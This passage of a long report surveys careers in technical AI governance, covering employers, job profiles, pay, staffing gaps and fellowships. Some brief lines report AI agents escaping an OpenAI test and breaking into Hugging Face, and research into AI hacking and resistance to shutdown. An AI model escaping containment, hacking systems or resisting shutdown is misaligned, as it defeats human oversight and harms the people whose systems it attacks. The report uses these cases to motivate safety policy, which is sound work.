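| Location and citizenship | Washington or Boston, and some posts may need a security clearance | Remote from most countries, with a preference for Washington | Berkeley preferred, with visas possible for very promising candidates |
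| Size | More than 75 in the whole centre | Up to two hires in this round | Three current researchers on an undated team page |

RAND's column combines several advertisements. The degree requirement comes from a 2025 advertisement for a *Technical AI Policy Research Scientist* in Washington. ClearanceJobs, a site for people with security clearances, listed that job at the "Secret" clearance level, which generally only US citizens can hold. The Boston job is *AI Policy Resident* (2026). RAND's minimum qualifications for visiting AI security residents at the associate level included a PhD in a technical field.

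GovAI has offices in London and Washington and strongly prefers staff to work in them, according to *Hiring Associate*, its advertisement for an operations post. 80,000 Hours also lists METR and Apollo Research, which test models, and Palisade Research, which studies dangerous abilities such as hacking and resisting shutdown and explains them to policymakers. 80,000 Hours expects third-party auditing to grow as more AI rules take effect. Auditors may then check companies' compute use and information security as well as their models.

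### Four recurring profiles

The most common vacancy is for a technical policy analyst, who turns a technical risk into a proposal that a government or company could carry out. IAPS wants people who can "back-chain" from threat models to policies, starting with a harm and working backwards to a rule that would prevent it. For example, the agents that escaped an OpenAI test and broke into Hugging Face needed a route to the internet and enough time before anyone stopped them. An analyst could propose that developers run hacking tests only on networks with no outside connection, and that someone outside the testing team confirm this before each test. The proposal would also have to cover tests that need the internet, or companies would ask for an exemption large enough to defeat the rule.

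Research engineers build the software behind such proposals. RAND wanted its associate AI security residents to develop threat models, write tools for evaluating AI hacking and explain the results in short policy briefs. A more senior post involved leading a team and managing its budget. The team would build systems that test AI models at each stage of a cyberattack, from preparing resources and breaking in to moving through a network and avoiding detection. That work is similar to AISI's work on cyber ranges, so an engineer could move between the two.

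Hardware specialists work on chips and data centres. IAPS's 2025 advertisement, *Researchers / Senior Researchers*, covers subjects including chip smuggling, China's efforts to make its own AI chips, and hardware features for verification. *Announcing* (Brewer and Barnett, 2025) describes more specific projects for MIRI's fellowship. One is to work out whether governments could prevent large training runs by limiting how fast groups of chips, called pods, can communicate with each other.

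A simple calculation shows what such a specialist has to do. Suppose several pods jointly train a model with 100 billion parameters, and each pod's link carries one gigabit per second. If each parameter's update takes 2 bytes, the pods have to exchange 200 gigabytes, or 1,600 gigabits, after every training step:

time per exchange = 1,600 gigabits ÷ 1 gigabit per second = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes

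At 100,000 steps, the exchanges alone would take about five years. A chatbot's answer is only a few kilobytes and would pass through the link in well under a millisecond. The limit therefore seems to block training while barely affecting ordinary use.

But a cheating developer could let each pod train alone for 100 steps at a time and compress the updates tenfold. That would leave 1,000 exchanges of 160 seconds each, or less than two days in total. The resulting model might be worse, and the specialist has to find out how much worse before recommending the limit. Brewer and Barnett ask fellows to examine the method's security assumptions and effectiveness as well as how to build it.

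Forecasters are in demand mainly at Epoch AI, and elsewhere forecasting is usually part of another job. IAPS's compute team wants researchers to put numbers on their answers even when they are uncertain, and to represent that uncertainty honestly. According to its publication list, MIRI's team has estimated how quickly developers can match older models with less compute and studied how inference affects compute thresholds.

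### Which requirements are firm

RAND's education requirements seem the firmest of the three employers', because RAND calls them minimums. Experience can replace a higher degree, so an engineer with a bachelor's degree and five years of relevant work could have applied for the 2025 post. Classified work also requires a security clearance, which takes time to get. Someone without US citizenship will usually find more options at IAPS or at an institute outside the United States.

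MIRI does not require a degree. Its team page includes a researcher who studied psychology, another who designed video games and a third with a master's degree in physics. All three had also taken part in MATS, a research training programme in AI safety, so in practice MIRI seems to look mainly for evidence of work on AI safety. It also wants candidates who will work toward its goals and broadly share its values, including the view that the world needs an "off switch" for AI. Someone who thinks governments should speed up AI development would be a poor candidate, however good their hardware knowledge.

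IAPS has few fixed requirements. Applicants need professional-level English and should be able to work full-time, but IAPS encourages people to apply even if they don't meet every requirement. It prefers candidates who are in Washington and have experience of defence, cyber operations or dealing with frontier developers, but it values fluency in AI governance and technical safety more than any of these. In *International Strategy Research Role OR Research Manager*, IAPS also said it might be able to sponsor visas for its international strategy team.

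For the September posts, IAPS planned a structured interview, a reference check and possibly a paid skills test. It told applicants not to send a cover letter or ask the hiring staff for a meeting. MIRI accepts applications at any time and describes the job as mostly reading, writing and meetings. One example task is to read a government's or developer's AI policy and write a report on its limitations. A candidate could do this before applying, since many of those policies are public.

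Contacts still matter, mostly for hearing about openings. IAPS described its September round as closed, asking readers to share the advertisement directly with strong candidates instead of posting it publicly. This reduces weak applications, but engineers who don't know anyone in the field are less likely to hear about the job, so they should check the institutes' own websites as well as job boards.

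Many of these posts are temporary. RAND's are fixed-term, and IAPS offered one-year contracts that could become permanent for its security team and for the posts described in *Institutional Resilience Researcher*. Short contracts are harder for people who have a family or must move to Washington for the job than for someone who wants to try policy work before returning to engineering.

### Technical and political jobs at AI companies

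According to 80,000 Hours, frontier AI companies employ governance staff in information security, policy, model evaluations and responsible scaling, which means matching a company's safeguards to its models' abilities. The evaluation and security teams need research engineers much like those at RAND or AISI, but these engineers have access to the company's unreleased models. Their results can directly affect a model's release, which a think tank's report rarely does.

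The policy teams often hire for political experience. According to Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026), OpenAI appointed Jessica Schumer, who had led Amazon's public policy work in New York, and Caulder Harvill-Childs, a Republican who had managed policy for Meta, in September 2026. Both will handle policy and partnerships in groups of US states. Thomas MacLellan, who will lead the company's state cyber defence policy, has more than twenty years of experience in cyber and public policy.

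According to The Next Web (2026), OpenAI's Strategic Futures team will study frontier risks, effects on jobs, and relations between AI companies, governments and society, and its work concerns the politics of AI more than the engineering. Dean Ball, who leads the team, told Axios that he would shape the company's frontier AI policy and internal governance (*AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026).

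Some engineers become negotiators. Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, led the talks that persuaded US officials to lift export controls on the company's most advanced models in 2026. He has since become its public face in Washington, according to NDTV Profit's *Trump Advisers Meet With Anthropic Executive Over AI Safety*. A dispute over a model's security is easier to settle if the negotiator understands the model, but few companies would give this job to a new hire.

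### Who pays, and what staff can publish

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, has funded many of the non-profit employers. It gave CSET $55 million to start work in 2019 and RAND more than $15 million for AI and biosecurity in 2023. It also funded Horizon's fellows in Congress. It is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, which discloses this in a career guide that lists Coefficient Giving among the organisations to work for.

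A foundation has no AI product to sell, so its money creates less obvious conflicts of interest than a developer's. The larger risk is that institutes depend on the donor. If it changes its priorities, several could cut staff in the same year, and researchers on short contracts would be the easiest to let go. As with the fellowships, the donor's interests also influence which subjects get attention. RAND is less exposed because it does a lot of work for the US government, though that gives it another powerful client.

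Some of the institutes' leaders also have ties to other institutes. Helen Toner, CSET's interim executive director, sits on GovAI's board, and Renan Araujo, IAPS's director of programmes, is affiliated with the Oxford AI Governance Initiative. Such links are normal in a small field and help researchers find collaborators. But an official may be less reassured when three connected institutes agree on a proposal than when three unconnected ones do.

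MIRI is open about wanting a halt to advanced AI development, so readers can allow for that. Its researchers have answered objections to their proposed international agreement, such as that countries would cheat or refuse to join. But a team that hires people who share its goal is less likely to conclude that the goal is wrong, so officials should also have the agreement reviewed by people who don't want a halt.

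Employers also differ in how much of their work they publish. MIRI's blog lists nine items from April to September 2026, at least three of them from fellows or another mentoring programme. But some of its technical governance team's work, including contacts with policymakers, isn't public by default, according to MIRI's *Manager (Technical Governance Team)*. IAPS researchers split their time between deep research and rapid responses to requests. A private answer may influence a decision more than a paper would, but it does little for a young researcher's reputation, so applicants should ask how much of their work they could publish.

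Company staff can learn things that outsiders can't, but are less free to discuss them. In October 2026, three researchers said that OpenAI had fired them, and wrote that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work", according to AP's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*. This is the researchers' account, and the causes of such dismissals can be multiple and disputed. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told AP that letting companies police themselves was no substitute for law. An engineer considering such a job should find out before signing what they could say publicly if they disagreed with a release, and who they could report a concern to.

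### Moving from government to AI companies

The Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) counts more than 100 senior Biden administration officials who have joined the AI industry, including 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and 9 at Meta. The organisation campaigns against such moves. Its count covers only one administration, so it doesn't show whether Democrats are more likely than Republicans to make them, and it doesn't separate technical specialists from other officials.

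Some people who moved from government to AI companies had worked on subjects close to technical governance. Morgan Dwyer and Benjamin Schwartz joined OpenAI after working in the Commerce Department's CHIPS Program Office, which subsidised chip manufacturing. Dwyer helped build the office's $39 billion investment portfolio, and Schwartz led its national security division. Anthropic hired several former staff of the National Security Council, including Tarun Chhabra.

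Republican officials and British advisers have also joined AI companies. Ball was a main author of President Trump's AI Action Plan before he joined OpenAI. Chris Liddell, a deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term, became a director of Anthropic in February 2026, according to Financial News (2026). Matt Clifford, the main author of Britain's AI action plan, took a senior post at Anthropic about a year after leaving Downing Street. Dnews' *Περιστρεφόμενες θύρες* (2026) reports that he will lead the company's work with governments outside the United States and continue to chair ARIA, a British public agency that funds research.

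Critics say that companies gain an unfair advantage by hiring former officials. Tom Brake, who runs the campaign group Unlock Democracy, told reporters that someone who takes inside knowledge of AI policy to a company soon after leaving government gives it a huge benefit. A former official may know which evidence persuaded ministers, where a regulator is short of staff and which rules colleagues thought unenforceable. For chip controls, even knowing which loophole worries officials most would be valuable.

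Hoping for a company job could also influence officials while they are still in government. A licensing officer who wants to work for a chipmaker has a reason to avoid angering it. This influence is hard to detect, because a lenient decision may also be the correct one. The Revolving Door Project describes the hires alongside the companies' lobbying, on which OpenAI spent $2.22 million and Anthropic $3.53 million in the first half of 2026. It doesn't identify a rule that changed because of a particular hire, so its evidence is stronger for concern about access than for a claim of corruption.

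Governments also lose expertise when officials leave, and Financial News reports that academics and policy experts fear these departures will affect future regulation. In June 2026, a senior adviser to the national cyber director was planning to leave, which Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described as a further loss of technical knowledge for the administration. Officials leave for many reasons, and a small office suffers whether they join a company, move to a university or retire.

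Clifford argues in his defence that companies and governments will make the most important decisions about AI together, and that he can help Anthropic become a real partner to countries that want a say. His argument has some force, since a company that employs people who understand regulators may supply better evidence and spot legal problems earlier. But Clifford is describing what he hopes to do for a company that pays him, and governments can get better evidence by demanding it, as the AI Office now can.

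A better argument for allowing these moves is that governments need people from the companies. If joining AISI or the AI Office meant never returning to industry, fewer frontier model specialists would apply. The Revolving Door Project wants a future Democratic administration to keep people who moved to AI companies out of senior posts, especially in AI policy and procurement. A ban that also covered engineers would exclude many people who know how large models are trained and tested.

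Moving from industry to government is already risky. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the top job at CAISI within days. An engineer who has worked at Anthropic might reasonably prefer to stay in industry.

Rules about particular conflicts would do less damage than a general ban. They could require former officials to wait a year or two before contacting their old office for a company, and bar them from ever working on cases they had handled. People arriving from a developer could be required to sell their shares and stay out of decisions about that developer for a time. The European Commission already checks its outside evaluators for recent contracts with developers. These rules wouldn't stop former officials from privately sharing what they remember, so governments would still have to assume that companies know how their agencies make decisions.

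## How scarce these people are, and why posts stay empty

Governments, institutes and AI companies recruit from the same small group of specialists, and many of these employers say there are too few. If they are right, a qualified engineer should find work easily, and governments should fund training. But a post can also stay empty because it has no funding, pays too little, or has rules that exclude the people who could do it, and training more engineers would solve none of those problems.

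### What employers and recruiters say

80,000 Hours makes the boldest claim about the shortage. Its guide to technical governance says that people with quantitative backgrounds are "badly undersupplied" in policy work and that there are far more open roles than qualified people, but it gives no figures for either. The organisation also has reasons to encourage applicants, since it runs a job board, advises people who want to enter the field, and shares its main funder with several of the employers it recommends.

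But the guide also says that a bachelor's degree in computer science is often highly valued in Washington, and universities produce many more computer science graduates a year than governance employers could hire. If a bachelor's degree is enough for many posts, those posts can't be empty for lack of technical knowledge. The scarce people must be the ones who also understand how policy is made, write well, will accept lower pay and know that the jobs exist.

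A small set of interviews from a few years ago supports this. People hiring for research institutes, think tanks and AI companies looked for candidates who could both judge whether a policy was a good idea and work out what each official would have to do to carry it out, but rarely found them. The hardest technical researchers to find were those who could take on a vague question, such as how well training models across many separate sites will work in the future. An institute can pay a contractor to answer a precise question, but much of the work in these jobs is deciding what to ask. Only two of the people interviewed spoke about technical work, so the interviews help describe the problem but don't show how large it is.

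Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that the government struggles to recruit people who can test AI models because they could easily earn more in the private sector, FedScoop reported. He had a reason to stress the difficulty, because he was answering a question about whether CAISSI, then called CAISI, needed more money. His explanation implies that the experts exist but work elsewhere.

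Academic work adds less independent evidence than it seems to. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that few fields face fiercer competition for talent than AI, and that people who can evaluate AI agents are scarcer still because agents are so new. But its claims about the AI Office's low pay and slow hiring rely on the 2025 article in Transformer. One of that article's main sources was Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which wants the AI Act enforced more strictly and, as the article disclosed, gives money to Transformer's publisher. Transformer also interviewed a member of the European Parliament, a staffing consultant and a think-tank researcher, so its account is credible, but the paper does not independently confirm it.

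### What job advertisements show

Counting job postings avoids relying on what employers say. Axipro (2026) analysed 3,519 AI job postings in eight EU countries and found about seven jobs building AI systems for every job governing them. The ratio was 16 to one in Sweden and 3.5 to one in Ireland. If every posting belonged to one group or the other, the sample contained about 440 governance jobs.

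Ali Hayat, founder of Axipro, cites a survey in which 98.5% of organisations called their AI governance staffing inadequate. Axipro sells compliance services, so it benefits when companies worry that they have too few compliance staff. Hayat also remarks that "surveys measure anxiety; job postings measure money", which is a good reason to trust the postings more than the survey. But the postings show that companies are trying to hire few of these people, not that such people are scarce. In a shortage, posts would stay open for months or reappear with higher pay, and you can't tell either from a single count of postings.

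Most of these jobs also aren't in technical governance. Two-thirds came from financial services and IT consulting, and fewer than three in ten mentioned the AI Act. Government administration posted only four governance jobs across all eight countries combined. Public bodies often advertise on their own websites, as the AI Office does, so a sample from commercial job sites could miss many of their posts.

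### How a shortage and a crowd of applicants can coexist

The best evidence that candidates are plentiful would be the number of applicants per post, which employers seldom publish. In *Make a difference* (2026), a call for a legal officer at the AI Office, the European Commission warns that it may receive a "large volume of applications" and will notify only the people it interviews. This is weak evidence, because the wording is probably standard and the post was for a lawyer. IAPS kept its September 2026 round off public job boards, which is better evidence because an employer short of good applicants would normally advertise as widely as it could.

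There are also few places. IAPS wanted up to two people in that round, Epoch AI has a few vacancies a year, and TechCongress usually takes fewer than 20 fellows at a time. A few hundred interested people are enough to make each of these competitive, even if none of them can design a chip.

The table follows two invented posts at the same institute from the first application to the job offer.

| Stage | Policy analyst | Hardware security specialist |
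|---|---|---|
| People who apply | 400 | 25 |
| Applicants who meet the citizenship rules | 240 | 10 |
| Eligible applicants who pass the skills test | 30 | 2 |
| Of those, people who would accept the salary | 24 | 0 |

The institute hires one analyst and rejects 23 others who could have done the job and would have taken it, while its hardware post stays empty. The rejected applicants would reasonably think the field is overcrowded, and the director that it is badly short of people.

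Higher pay might fill the second post by winning over one of the two people who passed the test. If the 15 ineligible applicants were as good as the eligible ones, dropping the citizenship rule would add about three more people who could pass. Training another hundred policy analysts would make no difference. Employers could publish these four numbers without identifying anyone, and outsiders could then tell why posts stay empty.

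### No money for the post

Staffing at the AI Office depends heavily on the budget. Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Eight think tanks repeated the figure in an open letter, according to AI Founders' Czech article *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). The office's safety unit has about 40 people, according to the New York Times, as cited in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026). On these numbers, about 120 more people are needed. The Commission expects to offer about 40 posts in 2027, so at least 80 of the posts needed would not be open to applicants.

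This calculation compares 40 posts across two units with the 40 existing staff of only one of them. The safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit together had 71 people in summer 2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. A Commission official gave a similar figure of 72 at the time.

| Staff counted | Target | Now | Missing | Still missing after 40 new posts |
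|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety unit only | 160 | 40 | 120 | At least 80 |
| Both units | 160 | 71 | 89 | 49 |
| Both units, with Axel Voss's target | 200 | 71 | 129 | 89 |

The figure for Pour Demain's target is probably between the first two rows, because the compliance unit also has other work. In every row, no post exists for more than half of the missing people, so higher pay or more graduates would not bring them in.

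Engineers have even fewer openings, because the 40 posts are also for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff. The European Commission doesn't say how it will divide them. If half went to technology specialists, that would be 20 openings across ten kinds of expertise, and they would depend on a budget that could still change.

The target is for 2030, however, so a gap in 2026 doesn't mean the office is failing to meet it. Growing from 71 people to 160 in three and a half years would take about 25 more people a year, and the 2027 posts would exceed that. When Voss called for more than 200 staff around the start of 2025, he counted about 30 people working on the Act. If he was counting roughly the same teams, they gained about 40 people in a year and a half, which is close to the rate needed.

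Short contracts will make the next step harder. If 15% of a staff of 110 left each year, the office would have to hire 16 or 17 people a year to stay the same size. In a letter of 18 May 2026, quoted by The Next Web, five members of the European Parliament said the planned resources did not appear "aligned with the scale and complexity" of the office's tasks.

The office has also struggled to fill the posts it planned. Gardhouse and colleagues report that it had 125 staff in late 2025, 15 short of its goal of 140. Pay, citizenship rules and slow procedures could have contributed. But this shortfall is much smaller than the gap between the office's plans and what the think tanks recommend, so in Brussels the lack of posts appears to be a bigger problem than the lack of people.

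Money limits CAISI even more. FedScoop reported that the centre's funding was $10 million in 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. If it had 50 staff, that would be $200,000 per person for salaries, benefits, computing and everything else. At the same rate, the $20 million in the House bill would pay for 100 people, and the $100 million that Jay Obernolte thinks necessary would pay for 500. With 500 posts, a shortage of skills would probably become obvious, because the centre would need far more technical specialists than AISI has hired since 2023.

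Britain may reach that point sooner. According to Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*, the £120 million for AISI is part of a package worth more than £600 million, which also includes £165 million for a biosecurity programme with its own laboratory and £60 million for AI-enabled cyber defences. Both efforts will probably compete with AISI for microbiologists and penetration testers.

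### Pay

Published pay figures are hard to compare because some are salaries and others include shares. Transformer reported the table's company figure and its range for the AI Office, which comes from the office's 2025 advertisements. Epoch AI's range comes from its 2026 advertisement for a researcher. Axipro took the consultants' rates from a 2026 salary report by VerifyWise, which sells AI governance software.

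| Employer | Reported pay | What to allow for |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $55,000 to $120,000 a year | Staff pay very little tax |
| AISI | Above ordinary civil service pay | Technical posts only |
| CAISI | Less than the private sector, according to Kratsios | Its whole budget is $10 million |
| Epoch AI | $100,000 to $250,000 a year | All staff work remotely |
| Independent AI governance consultants | $800 to $2,000 a day | Mostly compliance work, with no pay between contracts |
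| Leading AI companies | $1 million a year or more | Total package for sought-after technical staff |

A $1 million package is more than eight times the top of the AI Office's range, and lower tax can't close that gap. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who helped shape the AI Act, told Transformer that the office's salaries would look good in almost any other sector but "don't compete" in AI. András Baneth, the staffing consultant, said rigid pay scales make it hard for the Commission to offer a particular person more.

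The gap between the AI Office's pay and that of the leading companies matters only for people who could get a job at those companies. An academic or a retrained civil engineer may find the office's pay attractive, and it recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024. Low pay therefore mainly excludes people who have recently trained or tested a frontier model, and a regulator needs those people when it questions a developer's account of its own model.

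People who leave industry may give up job security as well as pay. 80,000 Hours warns that governance jobs are less secure than technical jobs in industry, especially when they depend on government funding or political appointments. Collin Burns's four days as CAISI's director are an extreme case. Governments that can't match industry salaries could offer longer contracts, which cost less than a pay rise and would also let a specialist finish a case.

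### Citizenship, languages and clearance

Siddhi Pal, of the European think tank Interface, told Transformer that the AI Office would struggle to fill posts even with more money, because there are so few AI experts with EU nationality, which applicants must have. Many of these experts move to the United States for higher pay or choose cities such as London, Paris or Amsterdam over Brussels, where the office is based.

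The language rule excludes fewer people than it might seem to. The European Commission's call for the legal post requires C1 (advanced) in one official EU language and B2 (upper-intermediate) in a second. English is an official EU language, so most German or Polish engineers who already work in English would meet this requirement, but an Irish engineer who speaks only English would not. An EU country must also recognize the applicant's degree, which can delay people who studied elsewhere.

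Pressure to balance nationalities has a less visible effect. The call encourages applicants from 14 under-represented countries, including Germany, the Netherlands and Poland, but it reserves no posts for them, and the stated basis for selection is merit. Baneth doubts there is a fixed rule on nationality and thinks an unspoken political wish for a varied staff is more likely. That wish may give engineers from those 14 countries a small advantage.

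In the United States, citizenship and security clearance requirements limit who can fill the most sensitive posts. Some of these limits are easy to defend, since someone who tests a model's ability to design weapons may see classified information. But where the work doesn't involve secrets, relaxing the rules is the quickest remedy available, because it widens the choice of candidates immediately, while a new university course takes years to produce graduates. AISI, which has few such limits on technical staff, grew to about 250 people in its first two years. Its better funding and higher pay also helped, so citizenship rules explain only part of the difference between London and Brussels.

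### Which skills look scarcest

The most likely shortages are in chip engineering and hardware security. 80,000 Hours names hardware and information security as areas where deep expertise is unusually valuable for governance. Its rough estimates from mid-2023 add up to no more than about 30 people working on compute governance, but they are more than three years old and don't measure how many people employers wanted to hire.

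The requirements of the work are a better reason to expect a shortage. Judging whether a chip could fall just below an export threshold takes years of training in chip design, and chipmakers want people with that training too. Candidates for a post at BIS also need to learn export law and usually need US citizenship. Few people meet all these requirements. Figures on how long BIS's technical vacancies stay open would test this reasoning.

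The evidence for a shortage of ordinary cybersecurity skills is weaker, at least in Brussels. According to Pisonero Hernández, Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament that most people in the AI Office's safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The office has therefore recruited such people, though perhaps not enough of them or the most experienced.

People who can evaluate AI agents are probably scarce for now, as Gardhouse and colleagues argue. After agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, regulators, companies and testing institutes all had reason to want them at the same time. That shortage could shrink quickly if governments fund the posts, because nobody has decades of experience with agents and a good software engineer can learn to build and run the tests in months. But training a chip designer takes years, so if governments plan to verify where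 chips are and what they compute, they will need to start recruiting well before the rules take effect.

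## Entering the work from a technical background

Chip designers and machine learning engineers who want to work on governance already have the skill that takes longest to learn. They usually know little about the relevant rules and institutions, and have nothing to show that they can apply their technical skill to governance. They can fix both problems in their spare time before they apply for anything.

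### From a policy question to an application

The case for the steps below rests on career advice and a few documented examples. Nobody appears to have compared people who followed these steps with people who applied without doing so.

An engineer should start with one policy question that their training helps to answer. The question doesn't have to be sophisticated. *Techies Wanted*, a guide for technical people worried about AI risk, describes an influential policymaker who didn't know that fine-tuning a model takes a small fraction of the compute used to train it. Learning this apparently persuaded them to favour restrictions on the open release of some models. If after a week or two the engineer still can't name an official who could act on the answer, the question is too broad.

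The next step is to learn how the relevant rule or institution works by reading the rule's text, the agency's replies to public comments and a recent decision. Engineers who skip this tend to propose things the institution can't do, such as having AISI block a model's release, or to repeat objections BIS answered years ago. 80,000 Hours recommends Emerging Tech Policy, a free website from the Horizon Institute that explains how Congress, federal agencies and think tanks work.

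An engineer can publish a short analysis with one calculation and one recommendation. The recommendation should be clear and depend on the calculation. According to 80,000 Hours, a single substantive and widely read analysis can quickly establish someone as a credible voice, even without a long CV. Most analyses don't become widely read, but a good one still gives employers work to evaluate.

People who work on the question should then criticise the analysis. A graduate student whose work was related to quantum-computing hardware spent about 100 hours exploring AI hardware policy and published the results in *What does it mean to become an expert in AI Hardware?* The student's first impression was that one more hardware expert would do little to improve forecasts of AI progress. A researcher who made such forecasts disagreed in the comments, explaining that the leading forecast relied on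 chips' sale prices and left out costs such as power and networking, and offered to talk. That is a good outcome, even though the student's impression was probably wrong. It's a bad sign if only friends reply, or if a specialist says that nobody needs the answer.

The last step is to apply for a fellowship or a job. A fellowship pays for a few months of supervised work, though experienced engineers can sometimes go straight into a job. One rejection is weak evidence of someone's ability when a programme takes fewer than one in 100 applicants, but several rejections at the same stage can help show what to improve. Someone who keeps failing the written test needs practice in writing, and someone who never reaches it probably needs stronger published work.

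### Research fellowships

GovAI, IAPS and MATS run research fellowships that last about three months. Their fellows work on a project with a mentor, unlike placement fellows in Congress.

Fellows on GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* spend two weeks exploring the field and then choose their own topic. GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* is the Washington version. IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* begins with two weeks in Washington for all fellows, who usually join their supervisor's existing work. The mentors listed in MATS's *Policy and Governance* supervise work on data-centre inspections, export controls, AI verification and auditing.

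The terms of the next MATS round come from *MATS Winter 2027 applications are now open*. The selection figures come from GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), IAPS's *2025 Year in Review* (2025) and MATS's *Does the policy/governance rubric work?*, an analysis of its summer 2026 round.

| Programme | Next round | Pay | Selection | Outcome it reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | 12 weeks from 18 January 2027, in London or Washington | £12,000 in London, $21,000 in Washington | 81 fellows and 18,000 applications in 2025 (0.45%) | About 60% of alumni have a longer-term AI governance role a year later |
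| IAPS | 12 weeks from 22 February 2027, in Washington, London or remotely | $18,000, or $24,000 for senior fellows, plus $3,000 in either city | 29 fellows from over 5,600 applicants in 2025 (0.5%) | Alumni have joined RAND, the Institute for Progress and others |
| MATS | 12 weeks from 19 January 2027, mainly in Berkeley and London | $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel | About 120 offers to 2,200 applicants in summer 2026 (5.5%) | 75% of alumni from before 2026 work in AI safety or security |

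Applications for all three rounds have closed, but GovAI and MATS run several rounds a year. Applicants who need a visa should look first at GovAI's London fellowship, which sponsors one, or at MATS, which supports US exchange visas.

GovAI's fellowship has become slightly easier to get into, despite the rise in applications. The number of fellows rose by 125% to 81 in 2025, which implies about 36 in 2024, when GovAI received 9,700 applications. The success rate therefore rose from 0.37% to 0.45%, although the director's introduction to the report gives 74 fellows instead of 81. MATS's rate is 12 times as high, but this may reflect who applies as much as how hard the programme is to enter.

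MATS mentors ranked 25 of the 373 applicants for technical governance (7%), though not every ranked applicant gets an offer. MATS also used a language model to rate applicants' research skills from their application materials. When one ranked and one unranked governance applicant are picked at random, the ranked one has the higher rating 79% of the time. Mentors ranked none of the 91 applicants with low ratings. A writing test did little better than chance at predicting who would be ranked, but only 82 people took it. These results suggest that mentors look for research skills, so a finished piece of research is probably the best preparation.

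### What the outcome figures show

The programmes themselves reported the outcome figures in the table. MATS's 75% covers all its tracks, most of which aren't about governance. MATS's analysts also warn of a "strong opt-in bias" in its alumni surveys, because engaged alumni are more likely to reply. If 46% of alumni answer a survey and 80% of those who answer work in the field, the true share could be anywhere from 37%, if none of the others do, to 91%, if all of them do.

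Even an accurate placement figure wouldn't show how many alumni would have found the same jobs without the fellowship, because programmes this selective choose people who already had good prospects. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* reports that Chris Clay, who had collected more than 600 alumni profiles from nine fellowships, asked in January 2024 for someone to study this, and that apparently nobody has. A programme could estimate its effect by comparing the last applicants to get an offer with the first ones to miss out, since the two groups should be very similar.

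Fellowships also lead to other fellowships. Pivotal Research runs a nine-week funded programme in London that includes technical AI governance. Pivotal Research and BlueDot Impact's *Inside Pivotal* lists MATS and IAPS among the places Pivotal fellows went next. A "placement" may therefore be another three months of temporary work, so applicants should ask how many alumni have permanent jobs.

### Courses

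Short courses are much easier to fit around a job. BlueDot Impact, a non-profit, teaches AI governance and safety online in small groups. Its *AGI Strategy* course is a free 25-hour introduction, partly for engineers who want to redirect their skills. Its *Frontier AI Governance* course takes six or seven hours a day for six days, or can be spread over several weeks. Graduates can apply for small grants, including some for career changes.

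BlueDot Impact says it has trained more than 5,000 people since 2022 across all its courses. It names impressive employers of its alumni, but that list doesn't show what share of them found such jobs. A course is most useful for the second step, learning how the institutions work, and won't distinguish an applicant from the thousands of others who took it.

### A chip design engineer

A chip designer's first project could be a comment on BIS's November rule, which is open for comments until 19 January 2027. The rule's limit of 12 million TPP per data centre doesn't account for memory speed, even though a chip has to read all the weights the model uses to produce each token.

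By commonly reported figures, the H20 reads 4 terabytes per second from memory and the H100 reads 3.35. If the limit counts every chip's TPP in the same way, it allows about 5,070 chips like the H20, compared with 758 H100s. Together, the H20-type chips would read from memory eight times as fast, so the data centre could run trained models much faster for the same TPP.

The designer could propose a second limit on total memory speed. They would first have to check which chips count toward the total under the rule, and whether any data centre outside China would buy chips like the H20. They would also need to learn the basics of export law and read BIS's replies to earlier comments, because their comment won't add much if BIS has already considered the point.

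Chip design leads most naturally to chip policy research at a think tank, and later to BIS for US citizens. Designers will compete with people who know less about hardware. Tao Burga, for example, had recently finished a bachelor's degree when he became a 2024 fellow at IAPS. He studied on-chip governance mechanisms, co-wrote a paper with CNAS about the mechanisms' value to US chip companies, and then joined a policy institute. A designer's advantage is being able to answer questions that he couldn't have, such as which chip a company would build to get around a new limit.

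The project might take 100 hours, or ten weeks at ten hours a week. A senior IAPS fellow in Washington would then receive $27,000 for three months, so someone who earned $200,000 a year would give up about $23,000 in salary, plus any company shares due in that time. More than half of IAPS's last cohort extended their fellowships by 4 to 12 weeks, so the designer should budget for almost six months.

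### A machine learning engineer

The EU AI Act calls for standardised evaluation protocols, and a machine learning engineer could show why these should set a fixed token budget. They could compare how an openly available model performs on 50 public coding tasks with limits of 200,000 and 2 million tokens per attempt, making five attempts at each task under each limit. That would use at most 550 million tokens, which would cost $275 at 50 cents per million.

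If the model solved 20% of the tasks with the small budget and 45% with the large one, a developer free to choose the budget could report the lower figure. The engineer could then recommend that developers publish results for both. If the two results were close, the project would not make its point, but the results would still be worth publishing because they would suggest that the smaller budget is enough for tasks like these.

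An engineer already knows how to run a test, but has to learn how a regulator would use the result and how much an attacker could afford to spend. The most likely jobs are in model evaluation at AISI, the AI Office, an independent evaluator or an AI company.

Severin Field took a longer route. He has a master's degree in computer science and worked on AI software at Intel. He then completed a MATS fellowship and another at IAPS, where he contributed to a report on democratic oversight of AI. At 2027 rates, the two fellowships would pay about $36,000 for six months of work, with housing included for three of those months. An engineer earning $200,000 a year would make $100,000 in the same time. Field's career shows that technical people can end up working on questions that involve little engineering.

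### A physicist

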